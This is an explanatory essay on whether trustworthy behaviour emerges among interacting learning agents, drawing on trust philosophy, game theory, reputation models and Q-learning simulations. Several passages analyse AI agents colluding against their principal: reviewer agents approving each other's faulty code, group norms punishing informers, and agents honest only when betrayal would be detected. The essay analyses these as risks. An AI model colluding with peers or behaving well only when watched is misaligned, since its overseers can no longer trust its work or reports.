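# Whether Trustworthy Behaviour Can Emerge from Peer Interaction among Learning Agents

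## What it would mean for trustworthy behaviour to emerge

Learning agents are computer programs that choose actions and change how they choose based on experience. Many now work alongside other such programs, trading, dividing up tasks, passing on information and checking each other's results. When one agent depends on another, the other may be able to gain by letting it down. Designers can try to prevent this with rules, monitoring or training aimed at honesty. An older idea, which game theorists and biologists developed for people and animals, is that agents may come to behave in a trustworthy way towards one another simply because they meet repeatedly, remember what happened and adjust. Researchers study whether this happens among artificial agents through game theory, computer simulation, experiments with systems built on large language models, and observation of such systems in use.

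Success could mean that an agent becomes trustworthy toward the partners it deals with, or that it also becomes trustworthy toward outsiders, meaning anyone outside the group whom the group's conduct affects. Outsiders include the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose rules it should follow. Good conduct toward partners does not guarantee good conduct toward outsiders, and can come at their expense.

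### Trust, reliance and cooperation

An agent trusts another when it accepts a risk that depends on what the other does, expecting the other not to exploit it. The first agent is the trustor and the second is the trustee. A trustee is trustworthy if it honours that trust when betraying it would bring a short-term gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so either can exist without the other. For example, a trustor may trust a cheat, and an honest trustee may find nobody willing to deal with it. An experiment that records only how often agents take the risk may therefore be measuring the trustors' gullibility instead of the trustees' trustworthiness.

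Reliance is a weaker relation than trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will toward them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in a shop may still buy food there, relying on new security guards to scare the poisoner off. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

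Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that this is milder than the view many later philosophers took from her, that every breach of trust is a betrayal. Her wording suits software better, because an agent may fail a partner by losing track of the task, and a researcher who counts every such failure as betrayal will mistake incompetence for treachery.

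Good will is hard to establish in a program, but the political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require it. *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) describes trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you because you value continuing our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account (quoted in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). Hardin presents this as one important and common reason for thinking someone trustworthy.

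The two accounts differ on whether customers trust a shopkeeper who keeps his food safe in order to keep their business. For Baier, customers who count on his concern for profit are relying on him, and they trust him only to the extent that they also count on him to want them unharmed. For Hardin, an interest in continuing the relationship is itself a ground for trust. Hardin's account is easier to study in artificial agents because an experimenter can set the payoffs and the number of future meetings but can neither set nor observe good will. But if a trustee's only reason for honesty is the relationship, it has no reason to be honest with strangers or after the relationship ends.

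The definition of trustworthiness above allows any motive but requires temptation. A program that always returns a partner's money because its code contains no other option is reliable, but it could count as trustworthy only if it were able to keep the money and would profit from doing so.

Cooperation is different again, since even workers under an overseer with a whip cooperate. In Baier's account, they need to count at least on the overseer doing his part. The usual laboratory model of cooperation, the Prisoner's Dilemma, does not isolate trust either. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A player who cooperates risks being exploited and also declines to exploit the other, so an observer cannot separate the trust in the move from the trustworthiness.

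### The one-shot trust game

The trust game separates trust from trustworthiness by testing them in different players at different moments. In the version used by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Decoding trust*, the trustor starts with a stake of 1 and can either keep it, which ends the game, or hand it to the trustee. If the trustor hands it over, the stake triples, and the trustee then either returns half or keeps everything.

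| Outcome | Trustor gets | Trustee gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust honoured | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Trust betrayed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the two meet once, each cares only about its own payoff, and each knows this about the other. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, from the last decision to the first. At the last decision, the trustee holds 3. Returning half would leave it with 1.5, so it keeps everything. The trustor can predict this, so it expects 0 if it hands over the stake and 1 if it keeps it. It therefore keeps the stake, and the pair ends with a total of 1 when 3 was available.

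The trustee is worse off because it is free to betray. It ends with nothing, but would have had 1.5 if it could have bound itself to return half. A promise does not help, because nothing holds the trustee to it when it decides.

If the trustor is unsure what kind of trustee it faces, its choice depends on the probability p that the trustee honours the trust. Handing over the stake brings 1.5p on average, which beats the safe 1 only when p is greater than two-thirds. The size of the return also matters, because when the stake triples, even a perfectly dependable trustee must return more than a third of the tripled amount for the trustor to gain.

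People do not behave as the backward argument predicts. Zheng and colleagues summarise laboratory experiments from several countries in which, on average, trustors sent 50% of their initial money and trustees returned 37% of the earnings. The protocols varied, but where the amount sent is tripled, a 37% return pays the trustor 1.11 for each unit sent, slightly better than breaking even. This is encouraging for artificial agents, but it is also a reason for caution, because a system trained on human writing may show human levels of trust in its first game, before it has learned anything from a partner.

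The backward argument also depends on the agents not meeting again. If they expect to meet again, a trustee that betrays now may lose the stake it would have received in the next round. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a next-round payoff relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1.5 in the next round is worth 1.35 now. With a discount factor of 0.2, it is worth only 0.3, so losing a partner matters little to an agent that discounts so steeply.

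### How an agent can learn from its peers

The backward-induction argument assumes that players reason the game through. Learning agents may not do this, and may reach a different outcome. Peer learning covers every case in which an agent changes its behaviour because of what other agents do, say or are rewarded for.

The barest form is learning from one's own payoffs. A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its actions by trial and error to raise its total reward. The players that Zheng and colleagues simulated use a standard method called Q-learning. Each player keeps two tables of scores, one for its turns as trustor and one for its turns as trustee. A table has a row for each situation the player can be in, here the moves that the pair has just made, and a column for each action open to it. The player usually takes the action with the higher score, and now and then picks at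 random in order to explore. After each round it corrects the score of the action it took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ is the discount factor. Take a trustee whose scores all start at zero, with α at 0.1. Betraying once earns a reward of 3 and raises the score for betraying to 0.3. Honouring trust once earns 1.5 and raises the score for honouring to only 0.15, so the trustee first learns to betray.

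The last term of the formula can reverse that lesson. Suppose that honouring trust leads to a situation whose best score is 3, because the partner will invest again, while betrayal leads to one whose best score is 1. With γ at 0.9, honouring is worth 1.5 + 2.7 = 4.2 and betraying is worth 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. With γ at 0.2, honouring is worth 2.1 and betraying 3.2, so betrayal scores higher. The partner affects this calculation only through the rewards and situations that follow from its moves, and is not represented as someone with interests.

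An agent can also imitate successful peers. In most earlier models of how trust evolves, as Zheng and colleagues note, players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Learning from one's own payoffs gives each agent a policy shaped by its own history, whereas imitation spreads existing policies, bad ones as readily as good. If a betrayer earns 3 and an honest trustee earns 1.5, an agent that compares earnings after a single round copies the betrayer. Modellers have therefore often added something to make honesty visible or profitable, such as reputation, which is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it.

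Language-model agents can also learn by reading. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A language-model agent is such a model acting through tools and messages. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task, but the text it reads keeps changing as messages, logs and its own saved notes come in. A note that a certain partner twice delivered false results may make the agent check that partner's next delivery. If the note is deleted, the agent treats that partner as one it has never dealt with.

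Developers can instead train the model further on the outcomes of its interactions, which changes its weights. What the agent learns this way persists after the conversation ends, even if its notes are erased, and carries over to partners it has never met.

These ways of learning overlap. An agent can learn from payoffs or peers, and it can store what it learns in its context or its weights. For example, a language-model agent might read about a peer's successful behaviour in a shared log and later have that behaviour trained into its weights.

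### Three tests for later evidence

Behaviour in a group is emergent if nobody specified it for the members and it disappears once their interaction, or the memory of it, is removed. Evidence that trustworthiness has emerged must therefore pass a test for each condition. A third test concerns people outside the group.

Trustworthy behaviour counts as emergent only if nobody instructed the agents to behave this way and a single agent did not already do so alone. The simulated players of Zheng and colleagues have a known starting point, a strategy drawn at random. Language models, by contrast, have already absorbed a great deal of human writing about promises and betrayal, and developers usually train them further to be helpful and honest. Fifty rounds of honoured trust between two language models are weak evidence of emergence if the same model, with the same instructions and no history, already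 returns half the money to a stranger. The same is true if the instructions include a line about being a good team member.

In the removal test, the experimenter takes away the interaction, or the agent's memory of it, and checks whether the trustworthy behaviour disappears. The experimenter might wipe the agent's notes, hide the record of past conduct or give the agent a new partner every round. If the agent learned the behaviour through changes to its weights, the right comparison is with a copy of the model that had the same amount of training without peers. Removal can mislead, because an agent that loses its memory may also lose track of the task and fail its partners out of confusion. It is safer to replace only the record of the partner's conduct, using irrelevant text of the same length.

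The remaining test is whether the behaviour holds toward outsiders as well as partners. Two programming agents in one company, for example, might be required to review each other's work before release, with a bonus for each fault the reviewer reports. One agent submits careless work, taking the risk that the reviewer will report the faults and collect the bonus. The reviewer approves it instead. The next day the roles are reversed, and the first agent approves the other's careless work. Each has honoured the other's trust and given up an immediate gain to do so, but the company, their principal, releases faulty software. The agents are trustworthy partners by the definition above and, on Hardin's account, this is because each values the continuation of the arrangement. The arrangement is also collusion, meaning joint behaviour that benefits the agents involved at the expense of outsiders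 and against the rules they are under.

*The LL game* (Gambetta and Origgi, 2012) describes a close human parallel, exchanges in Italian institutions where both sides promise high quality and deliver low. In its invented example, a university offers a visiting lecturer €900 for 15 hours of teaching but pays €600, the lecturer teaches 10 hours, and neither complains. The paper's payoffs show why this is stable. Each side gets 3 when both deliver low quality and only 1 when both deliver high. A side that delivers low quality and receives high gets 2, because it is embarrassed to be the only one to fall short. In these exchanges, the partner who does excellent work is the one who breaches trust. Both sides still talk as if standards were high, which helps hide the arrangement from outsiders.

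The evidence for this model is thin, consisting mainly of the two researchers' own experience of more than 100 professional dealings each, about 95% of which they say went wrong in some way. This is enough to recognise the pattern but not to estimate how common it is. Software agents may also lack anything like embarrassment, but they would not need it in a simpler case that Gambetta and Origgi describe. There, each side would still like to receive high-quality work, but both prefer two poor deliveries to two good ones because poor work takes less effort. Mutual slackness is stable in this case too. Two agents could be in this position if they gain from having their work approved and lose time by reviewing carefully. Experiments would be needed to show whether real agents settle into it.

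Criminal groups are the starker human case. In *Mafia* (2000, first published in 1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta calls the Sicilian mafia exemplary of cases where the public interest lies in breaking a group's internal trust and cooperation. In his account, Sicilians lived for centuries under rulers whose law they could not trust to be fair or to protect them, so they formed clusters around men who could enforce agreements privately. The clusters used violence to monopolise land, water and markets, and trust inside one came at the expense of trust elsewhere. Yet mafia members worried constantly about traitors and spies, and Gambetta suggests that the exploitation of distrust, rather than trust, may have held them together. A group can therefore harm outsiders even when its members are not very trustworthy towards one another, so friction between agents does not show that their principal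 is safe.

Baier treats trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C. In the case of the two programming agents, the company trusts the reviewer with the quality of the software, and the author trusts the same reviewer with its own standing. When the work is good, the reviewer can honour both by approving it, so an observer can't tell which loyalty is stronger. An experiment on the third test therefore has to include faulty work, which forces the reviewer to choose between them. More trust between the agents may even be the wrong thing to hope for. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who monitors another closely can still be said to trust them, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the question as open. The answer hardly matters to a principal who has hired a reviewer, because the reviewer's job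 is to monitor closely.

The basic trust game cannot provide evidence on the third test because it has only two players, and nobody else gains or loses anything whether the trustee honours the trust or betrays it. Agents that learn to honour trust in this game could pass the tests of origin and removal without being tested on the third. A study that covers the third test has to add a third party with something to lose.

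## What game theory predicts

Repetition gives a trustee something to lose. Suppose the same trustor and trustee play the trust game round after round in fixed roles, and the trustor hands over the stake every time until the first betrayal and never again afterwards. A trustee that returns a share w of the grown stake keeps 1 − w of it in each round. With a discount factor d, and counting in units of the grown stake, that income is worth

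(1 − w) + d(1 − w) + d²(1 − w) + … = (1 − w)/(1 − d).

Betrayal brings 1 now and nothing later, so honouring is at least as good when (1 − w)/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which simplifies to d ≥ w.

In the running example, where the stake triples to 3 and the trustee returns half, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, honouring trust forever is worth 15 to the trustee and betrayal is worth 3. At 0.2, honouring is worth less than 1.9, so the trustee betrays. The discount factor can reflect the risk that the relationship will end as well as impatience. A trustee that cares equally about all rounds, but faces a 10% chance of the relationship ending after each one, should also use 0.9.

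The trustor gains only if the return share w is above one-third, so a workable share must lie between one-third and the trustee's discount factor d. If d is below one-third, no such share exists.

The threat of refusing forever also has to be believable. After a betrayal, the trustor refuses because it expects another betrayal, and the trustee would betray because it expects the trustor never to trust it again, so each expectation supports the other. But both would earn more by starting afresh, and a trustee that expects forgiveness has little reason not to betray. At a discount factor of 0.9, the trustor can forgive after two rounds of refusal and still deter betrayal, because the trustee gains 1.5 by betraying but loses about 2.57 over those rounds. One round is not enough, because the trustee loses only 1.35.

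### When partners change

A trustee that meets a new partner every round can cheat one and move on, unless news travels. Let q be the probability that a betrayal becomes known to all later partners. Assume that the trustee betrays once, that trustors exclude it permanently if the news gets out, and that otherwise everything continues as before. Betrayal then gains w at once and puts at risk a future worth d(1 − w)/(1 − d). Honouring pays when

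q ≥ w(1 − d)/(d(1 − w)).

| Discount factor | Lowest q if the trustee returns 50% | Lowest q if it returns 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the running example, a patient trustee stays honest even if only one betrayal in nine is detected, while a trustee with a discount factor of 0.6 stays honest only if at least two in three are. This calculation assumes a single betrayal, but the threshold is the same for a trustee that plans to cheat every round until it is exposed, because each betrayal repeats the same gamble.

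Permanent exclusion is the more fragile assumption. A cheat that can return under a new name escapes it, and Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, point out that traders in electronic markets can easily create new identities. Delays in spreading news of a betrayal also weaken it. At a discount factor of 0.6, honouring trust forever is worth 3.75, while a single betrayal is worth 3.9 if exposure is certain but takes effect one round late.

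In principle, fear of spreading distrust can keep trustees honest even without records of past behaviour. Duffy and colleagues start from a "contagious" strategy that the economist Michihiro Kandori analysed in 1992. Under this strategy, a trustor who meets a cheat refuses everyone from then on, and a trustee who has cheated or met a refusal keeps every later stake. Distrust spreads from a single betrayal until it reaches the betrayer's own future partners. The threat works only in small groups. Suppose one of n trustees now keeps every stake. A cheated trustor who trusts again can expect 1.5(n − 1)/n. With four trustees this is 1.125, which is more than the safe 1, so the trustor goes on trusting and the distrust never spreads. In the running example, the threat is credible with at most three trustees.

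Duffy and colleagues tested the idea on people, in groups of three trustors and three trustees. A computer paired them anonymously and at random each round. After each round, the roll of a ten-sided die ended the game with probability one-fifth, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.8. A trustor could keep the stake and earn 35 points, or hand it over to the trustee, who then received 100 points and either returned 45 or kept them all. Universal honesty was an equilibrium, meaning nobody could gain by departing from it alone. Even so, players trusted, and honoured trust, only about a third of the time.

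Showing trustors each trustee's full record raised both figures significantly. Showing only the last choice helped when it followed a period without information, but when the experimenters reversed the order, they found no significant difference. The theory suggests that a short record is weak because a trustee who cheats can erase the evidence by acting honestly once.

In another version, trustors had to pay to see the full record. Only about a quarter did, yet trust and honesty were still significantly higher than without records. Some cheating is to be expected in such a market, because if every trustee were honest, no trustor would pay to look, and trustees could then cheat safely.

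### Many outcomes can be stable

Game theorists call the general result behind these calculations the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published it. It holds that if players are patient enough and can observe one another's conduct, repeated play can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure on its own. In the running example, a trustor can always secure 1 per round by keeping the stake and a trustee can secure only 0, so repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes.

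For instance, the trustee could honour trust three times and betray it every fourth time, with both sides expecting this. The trustor averages 1.125 per round and the trustee 1.875. At a discount factor of 0.9, the trustor does better to hand over the stake than to end the arrangement, even in a round when it knows it will be betrayed. Never trusting is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a trustor who deviates alone loses the stake and a trustee who deviates alone has nothing to return.

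The conditions do not depend on the interests of outsiders. Suppose each handover also reduces a bystander's payoff by 4. Trust adds 2 to the pair's combined payoff, so each trusting round leaves the three worse off by 2 overall. The trustee's threshold is still 0.5, because the bystander's loss appears in neither player's payoff. A principal can change the result only by changing the players' payoffs, for example by fining the agents or rewarding one for reporting the other.

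Group enforcement can also harm members of the group. Duffy and colleagues cite a result by the economist Pedro Dal Bó that when identical agents are paired at random, community enforcement can support unequal, caste-like systems that two fixed partners could not sustain. Punishment of deviation is therefore weak evidence that a group's rules are fair.

The theorem shows that trustworthiness is possible, but does not predict that it will arise. Which equilibrium a group reaches, if any, depends on where its members start and how they adjust.

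### Populations that copy success

In evolutionary game theory, agents follow simple strategies, compare earnings and tend to copy those who earn more, while a few switch at random. Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, simulated 500 trustors and 500 trustees in this way. Each trustee had a fixed return rate, and each trustor had a fixed probability of trusting someone it knew nothing about. After 500 rounds, the agents compared average payoffs in pairs. Leaving random switches aside, a peer that earned only 0.1 more per round had about an 88% chance of being copied.

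If trustees are anonymous, this process destroys trust. Trustors cannot tell honest trustees from cheats, so both receive stakes equally often. Cheats keep more, so other trustees copy them. Trustors who invest then earn less than those who keep their stake, so refusal spreads among trustors. The population reaches the outcome that backward reasoning predicts, but through imitation alone.

In *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013) made one change to the game, letting trustors sometimes know a trustee's return rate before they decide. Let q now stand for the chance of knowing the rate, and suppose that trustors without information always trust. A trustee that returns nothing receives a stake only from the uninformed, and keeps an average of 3(1 − q). One that returns just over a third also attracts the informed, and keeps about 2 every time.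 Honest trustees therefore earn more when q exceeds one-third, or more generally when q exceeds one divided by the factor by which the stake grows.

Below that level the population can cycle. At q = 0.2, trustees do better by cheating when more than half of the uninformed trustors trust, and better by being honest when fewer than half do. Prosocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), a plain-language account by one of the researchers, describes the sequence: trustees become trustworthy, trustors begin to trust, trustees exploit them, and trust falls again. An experimenter who stops during a trustworthy phase would record success, and the long-run average may look like a stable, moderate level of trust even though the population never settles at that level.

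Whether trustors can choose their partners affects how much trustees return. In Rauwolf and Bryson's simulations, trustees returned barely more than a third when the trustor had no alternative. Returns rose when trustors could choose among several trustees and more often knew their return rates, and under full information trustees gave back almost everything. Choice also reduced how much information about each trustee was needed to sustain trust. With four candidates, a 10% chance of knowing each one's rate gives a trustor a better than one-third chance of knowing at least one.

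Rauwolf and Bryson then let trustors evolve a minimum acceptable return. With several partners and partial information, trustors came to reject offers that were profitable but unfair, and the average minimum was near one half in a typical run. Rejecting these offers raised returns only if trustors were also willing to gamble on an unknown trustee, because otherwise a trustor who refused a poor offer just kept the original stake. Manapat and colleagues had found that large demands helped trustors but were not evolutionarily stable. Rauwolf and Bryson's simulations also fluctuated considerably, so the fair average was not a settled norm.

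These models make the trustee's problem easier than it is in practice. An informed trustor knows the rate the trustee will return, and the trustee cannot change it after receiving the stake. Real records describe past conduct, but a learning agent may behave differently next time. The models show how selection can favour an honest disposition that others can detect, but not whether an agent that could reconsider after receiving the stake would still act honestly.

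Copying may also work differently than most models assume. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices, and that people often copy others regardless of what those others earn. Agents that copy common behaviour could keep honesty or cheating common after it stops benefiting them.

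A newer model, presented in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), treats trust as a decision to check less often. Users repeatedly choose whether to adopt a developer's AI system and whether to monitor it, which reduces their payoff, while developers choose whether to make it safe. Suppose that adoption gives a developer a payoff of 4 per round, making the system safe reduces that by 1, there are ten rounds, and nobody fines unsafe developers. If users check every round and leave after an unsafe one, an unsafe developer earns 4 once, an average of 0.4 per round, while a safe developer earns 3 per round, so safe development spreads.

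Once every developer is safe, however, users who never check do better than those who pay to check, so others copy them. An unsafe developer then earns 4 per round, while a safe one earns 3. Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that users avoid, unsafe systems that users adopt widely, and safe systems that users adopt widely. The safe outcome arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. In this model, checking by users makes developers trustworthy, but users check less once developers are trustworthy, so something outside the relationship has to help keep developers safe.

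### Indirect reciprocity

Agents can also earn help from strangers by helping others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives a simple model of it. In each encounter, a donor may give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's public score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each strategy sets a threshold, and a donor using it helps anyone whose score is at least that high. Successful strategies leave more copies in the next generation.

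In one simulation of 100 agents, helping raised the recipient's payoff by 1 and lowered the helper's by 0.1. Each agent took part in an average of 2.5 encounters per generation, so the same two almost never met twice. After 166 generations, every agent's strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or more.

In the mathematical version, an agent's score is either good or bad, depending only on its last act as a donor. An agent that refuses to help keeps c but loses b if the next potential donor knows about the refusal, which happens with probability q. Cooperation can therefore be stable only if q > c/b. Agents must also interact for more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. When c is a tenth of b, this threshold is about 1.2 rounds with full information (q = 1), but 21 rounds at q = 0.11, just above the limit.

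The rule does not apply directly to the trust game, because a trustee that returns 1.5 gives the trustor exactly 1.5, so the cost of the return equals its benefit. The surplus comes from the trustor's decision to invest, and a good reputation benefits the trustee by attracting further investments. The condition derived above for changing partners captures this effect.

Cooperation was less common in larger groups because each agent sees a smaller share of the encounters. When about ten bystanders observed each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation was also prone to collapse. When everyone helps, agents that help indiscriminately do as well as those that look at scores, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then exploit them and take over until discriminating agents return.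 Checking declines in a similar way in Bashir and colleagues' model, but there the decline occurs because agents gain by skipping checks, while here chance is enough.

Simple scoring also penalises agents for enforcing the norm, because refusing to help a cheat lowers their own score. Later theorists proposed norms that also take the recipient's reputation into account. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which such norms, including the "leading eight", are evolutionarily stable. The leading eight are cooperative norms that allow a good agent to refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation.

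Under stern judging, one of the eight, observers approve of agents who help the good and refuse the bad, and disapprove of agents who do the reverse. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping a good recipient changes the helper's chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ. A good reputation is worth b in the long run, so the norm is stable when (1 − 2μ)b > c. If the cost of helping, c, is half the benefit, b, cooperation survives any error rate below 25%. The calculation assumes that all agents have the same opinion of everyone, which might be true if they used a common register but would not be if they relied on private memories.

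The same theorem covers norms that nobody would want. If all agents refuse help whatever the recipient's reputation, a good reputation brings no benefit, so refusing is stable. The theorem also doesn't specify which behaviour earns a good reputation. A group could use reputation to enforce silence as well as honesty, by giving a bad reputation to any member that reports a colleague's misconduct to their principal and to any member that keeps helping the informer.

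### The last round and the unobserved act

Every trustee in these models honours trust because it gains by doing so, which may not deserve to be called trustworthiness. Suppose both players know that the tenth round is the last. In round ten, the trustee would betray because it has no future gains to protect, so the trustor refuses to trust it. Since nothing in round nine can change that outcome, the trustee has no reason to be honest in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the trustor refuses from the start.

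Uncertainty about the trustee's character can stop this unravelling. *Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?* starts from a game in which some trustees prefer to honour trust and others prefer to abuse it, and the trustor does not know which kind it faces. Suppose the running example lasts two rounds and the trustor thinks there is a 70% chance that the trustee is honest. A selfish trustee that betrays at once gets 3 and reveals itself. If it honours trust first and betrays second, it gets 1.5 + 3d, which is better whenever d is above 0.5. Both kinds then honour trust in the first round, so good conduct in that round gives the trustor no evidence of what the trustee will do in the last.

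People do not follow the theory closely here. Duffy and colleagues ran a version with exactly five rounds, where the threat of contagious distrust cannot support honesty, and found about as little trust and reciprocity as in the open-ended version. The most likely explanation is that fear of spreading distrust did little to keep people honest in the open-ended game either.

Trustworthy behaviour is even harder to sustain when nobody can ever trace the act. With q at zero, the condition for changing partners fails for every discount factor below 1 and every positive return. Even a very long relationship gives a self-interested trustee no reason to be honest about something its partner will never discover.

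One reply comes from Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest, in which I trust you because you value our continuing relationship. It would then be odd to complain that your motive depends on the relationship, since my trust rests on that motive. The trustee also faces a real temptation. In each round of the running example it could take an extra 1.5 and does not, which satisfies the definition of trustworthiness used here. On this view, a trustee that betrays in a known last round was trustworthy only until that round, and a sensible trustor would not have relied on it there.

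The reply justifies calling this behaviour trustworthy, but the practical objection still stands. This kind of trustworthiness does not extend to undetectable acts, and the trustor needs to know that limit. When a principal delegates work because checking it takes substantial resources, much of what matters may also go undetected.

Human behaviour suggests that honesty can extend further. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* discusses an experiment by the economist James Cox in which some trustees divided money that a trustor had chosen to send, while others divided equal sums that no trustor had chosen to send. Both groups gave some away, which suggests a general willingness to share, but the first group gave more, so being trusted had an additional effect.

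Manapat and colleagues propose that such dispositions evolved where information was often available and then carried over to anonymous dealings. Their model assumes this carry-over, because it gives each trustee a single return rate for all occasions. Whether it happens in a learning agent depends on what the agent can distinguish. At a discount factor of 0.9, a trustee that returns half and cannot tell which betrayals would be discovered does best to honour trust every time, provided at least one in nine would be discovered. If it can tell, it does best to honour trust only when a betrayal would be discovered.

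## Simulations with reinforcement learners

In a repeated trust game, lasting trust and lasting refusal to trust can both be stable. Researchers can find out which one a given kind of learner reaches by letting the learners play. Reinforcement learners suit these simulations because they can start with no inclination to trust or distrust.

### Two learners in the trust game

*Decoding trust*, by Zheng and colleagues, simulates two players who swap roles every round. They learn by Q-learning, with a separate table of scores for each role, and the payoffs are those of the running example. In the main run, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and players choose at random 1% of the time.

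The last two figures are final values. To speed up learning, both rates start high and fall as the game goes on. After 100 rounds, the learning rate is still 0.6 and the players still make 40% of their choices at random.

At first, trustors invest about half the time and trustees honour trust about half the time. Trustors lose money because they gain only if trustees honour trust more than two-thirds of the time, so they invest less. Trustees also betray more often, because betrayal pays them more whenever a trustor invests. For about 100 rounds, play drifts towards the outcome that backward induction predicts.

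Betrayal then earns the trustee nothing, because no stakes arrive. Suppose a trustee scores betrayal at 3 and honouring trust at 1.5, and ignore future rewards for simplicity. At a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded betrayal cuts betrayal's score by a tenth. After seven of them the score is below 1.5, and the trustee switches to honouring. Honouring also earns nothing while the trustor refuses, so the trustee switches back and forth. But when a stake arrives in a round in which the trustee honours trust, both players earn 1.5, and each becomes more likely to repeat its move. From then on trust and honesty reinforce each other, and the trustee becomes honest slightly before the trustor becomes trusting.

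After about a million rounds, the pattern is stable. Trustees prefer to honour trust whatever happened in the previous round. Trustors invest if the trustee last chose to honour trust. If it last chose to betray, they refuse, a punishment that was not programmed into them.

The outcome depends heavily on how the players learn. The combination of trusting as trustor and honouring as trustee accounts for more than 60% of play only when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high. At a learning rate of 0.9, each new experience almost erases the old ones, and trust fails. It also fails at a discount factor of 0.1, because the next stake is worth too little to outweigh the gain from betrayal. Trust also falls steadily as players make more random moves. These failures bear on the removal test because the good behaviour disappears when players lack a usable memory or a reason to care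 about the next round.

In simulations where trust fails, trustees still choose to honour it about half the time, but this does not show that they are partly honest. They rarely receive a stake, so their choice seldom affects their score and they have little reason to prefer either action. Measures of trustworthiness in such simulations should therefore count only the rounds in which the trustee held a stake.

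The textbook threshold of 0.5 for the discount factor assumes fixed roles, so it does not apply here, where players alternate. An honest trustee waits two rounds for its next stake and has a turn as trustor in between. If any betrayal ended trust for good, a trustee that honoured trust would earn 1.5 in every round, while one that betrayed it would earn 3 immediately and then 1 in every second round. The threshold would rise to about 0.63. This is only a rough guide, because these trustors invest again as soon as the trustee changes its choice.

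The design makes recovery easier than it would be in practice, because both players choose in every round and the trustor can react to the trustee's choice even after keeping its own stake. A trustee can therefore show that it has reformed without giving anything up. Outside the simulation, a trustor that keeps its stake doesn't learn what the trustee would have done.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share that an honest trustee returns. Trust appears once the return covers the trustor's stake, as theory requires, and disappears when the trustee must return more than about 80%. Trust reaches high levels only if the trustee keeps at least half. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a desire for a fair division. A simpler explanation is that a trustee with a small share gains more by betraying and has less to lose when the trustor stops sending stakes.

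The result also holds in a ring of 50 players, where each deals with its two neighbours and trusting, honest play settles at around 70%. Players must be more patient and make fewer random moves than in the two-player case. A player that trusts one neighbour does not necessarily trust the other, so the learned honesty is still specific to each relationship.

### Trust is easier to learn than trustworthiness

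A trustor only needs to learn whether investing pays. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) studied this half of the problem alone, letting the trustor learn while the trustee followed a script. The trustor chose how many tenths of its money to send. It counted how often each amount had brought a return, used those counts to sample a plausible success rate for each amount, and sent the amount that looked best.

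The trustors learned to send either everything or nothing, depending on the expected return per unit sent. This return is the share the trustee gives back, times the probability that it gives anything back, times the factor by which the money grows. Sending everything is the best choice if the return is above 1. When the money was tripled, a trustee that returned half of it half the time yielded 0.75 per unit, and the trustors stopped sending. A trustee that returned all of it half the time yielded 1.5, and the trustors sent everything, so full trust can be a sound response to an unreliable partner.

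The Stag Hunt has a similar limitation. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002) reports simulations of a version in which each player gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Two Q-learners ended up both hunting the stag in about 73% of runs and both hunting hares in 13%.

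The payoffs favour this result. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the partner stays more than a third of the time, so it is better even with a partner that decides by coin flip. A player whose partner stays also has no incentive to leave, because staying yields 5 and leaving yields 3. The game therefore tests whether learners will take a chance on each other, but not whether they honour trust when betrayal brings a higher payoff.

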